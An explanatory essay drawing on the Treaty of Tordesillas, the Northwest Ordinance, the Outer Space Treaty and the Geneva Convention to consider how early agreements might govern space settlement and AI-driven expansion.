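Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. In June 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the non-Christian world along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The negotiators had no map of the land they were dividing, and Columbus believed it was part of Asia. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea. The treaty did not specify which of the islands to measure from, and the joint expedition that was meant to locate the line never sailed.

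The Treaty of Tordesillas helped keep Spain and Portugal from fighting over the Americas for well over a century. They corrected it with new agreements. When their ships reached the Spice Islands from opposite directions, both claimed them, and in 1529 Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats. By 1750 Portuguese settlers had gone so far beyond the treaty's line in South America that the two countries agreed to replace it.

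Spain and Portugal could agree so quickly on the Treaty of Tordesillas partly because they left everyone else out. France, England and the Netherlands hadn't signed it, and they founded colonies on both sides of the line. The people already living in the Americas had no say, and both empires conquered them. Two leading AI powers might divide space just as fast, but any third party able to launch a probe could ignore their agreement. Renegotiation would also be harder, since Spain and Portugal could hear from their colonies within months, while messages from other star systems would take years or longer.

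In July 1787, before most American settlers had arrived, the Congress of the United States passed the Northwest Ordinance, which made rules for the land between the Ohio River and the Great Lakes. It included six articles that were to "forever remain unalterable, unless by common consent" of the original states and the people of the territory. One banned slavery, and another promised that any part of the territory with 60,000 free inhabitants could become a state on equal terms with the first thirteen.

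The older states kept the promise of equality. Ohio joined in 1803, followed by Indiana, Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin, and none of them was reduced to a colony. The ban on slavery was less effective at first. The territory's governor decided that it did not free people already enslaved there. Lawmakers in Indiana and Illinois then let masters bring in Black workers under "indentures", contracts that some had to sign for terms as long as 99 years. The census of 1820 counted 917 enslaved people in Illinois.

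Slaveholders repeatedly asked Congress to suspend the ban, but it refused. In 1824 Illinois voters rejected a convention that would probably have legalised slavery, by 6,640 votes to 4,972. None of the five states ever became a slave state. The early ban probably helped by discouraging slaveholders from moving there, which left fewer voters with an interest in changing it. A ban on cruelty in the first settlements around other stars might likewise work partly by affecting who chose to go. It would also need clear rules about victims already there and about contracts that amount to slavery under another name.

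Congress broke a different promise from the same document, which was never to take Native Americans' land without their consent, except in wars it considered just and lawful. Within eight years the army had defeated an alliance of Native nations and forced them to give up most of what is now Ohio. Congress had reasons to keep the loyalty of the settlers who benefited from the promise of statehood, and those settlers could vote, while the Native nations had no vote in Congress even though it interpreted the promise made to them.

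The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before anyone walked on the Moon. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to territory in space. No country has since claimed sovereignty over the Moon, and none is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Both superpowers accepted the ban on claims partly because neither knew which of them would land first.

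The treaty is much less clear about resources. It forbids national "appropriation" but does not specify whether a company may own the metal it digs out of an asteroid. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they mine, and some lawyers think this breaks the treaty. The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. According to Carnegie Council's *Space Diplomacy*, the accords are meant as an update to the treaty and have more than 50 signatories. Russia and China have not signed.

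The treaty's drafters were thinking about the space programmes of their own time. According to The Space Review, they assumed that states would run everything in space. *How to Make the Future Better* points to the treaty's repeated phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", in which nearly all the resources in the solar system are an afterthought. Any member can also withdraw with one year's notice. This has done no visible harm so far, because nobody has had much to gain by leaving. A faction with probes ready to launch would have far more to gain, and the others would have only a year to respond, which is a short time.

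### Drafting before a crisis

As of the end of 2026, no governments are negotiating a founding agreement for interstellar settlement. MacAskill thinks space policymakers ignore the subject because they consider rapid expansion almost impossible within 10 to 30 years.

Governments' existing agreements about AI deal with more immediate matters than large-scale expansion. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to cooperate on understanding the risks of advanced AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Axios' *First look* (2026) also focused on the more immediate proposal in *AI 2040*, which is to slow the development of superintelligence so that the world has time to prepare.

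*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how terms for that nearer problem could be drafted early. It contains the full text of an example treaty and a plan for reaching it in stages, although its authors do not expect governments to adopt it soon. Such a treaty would also give people more time to negotiate over space, because it would delay the AI that might make probes cheap.

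A 2026 forum post proposes similar "seed documents" for the long-term future. It predicts that leaders will make the important decisions in a hurry and borrow whatever wording is available. Its main example is the first Geneva Convention. The Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw the aftermath of a battle in 1859 and published a book in 1862 proposing rules to protect the wounded. A committee of five took up the idea, and governments signed the convention in 1864. However, Dunant's proposals were unusually easy to accept because every army had wounded soldiers and no country had to give up territory.

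80,000 Hours' *Space governance* accepts that early work could make an irreversible mistake in space less likely, but says it is much less clear how to have real influence there than on the problems 80,000 Hours recommends most highly. Early drafts could also do harm, because leaders with no time to think may copy a text along with its errors. Drafters could reduce this risk by publishing several competing versions, marking which clauses rest on guesses about technology, and giving those clauses an early expiry date.

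The forum author thinks it is much too soon to divide the solar system, but suspects that some of the drafting has already begun in the documents AI companies now publish to describe the values they want their models to have. If those models later help design their successors or advise the people negotiating over space, the wording of those documents could influence the terms they agree on.
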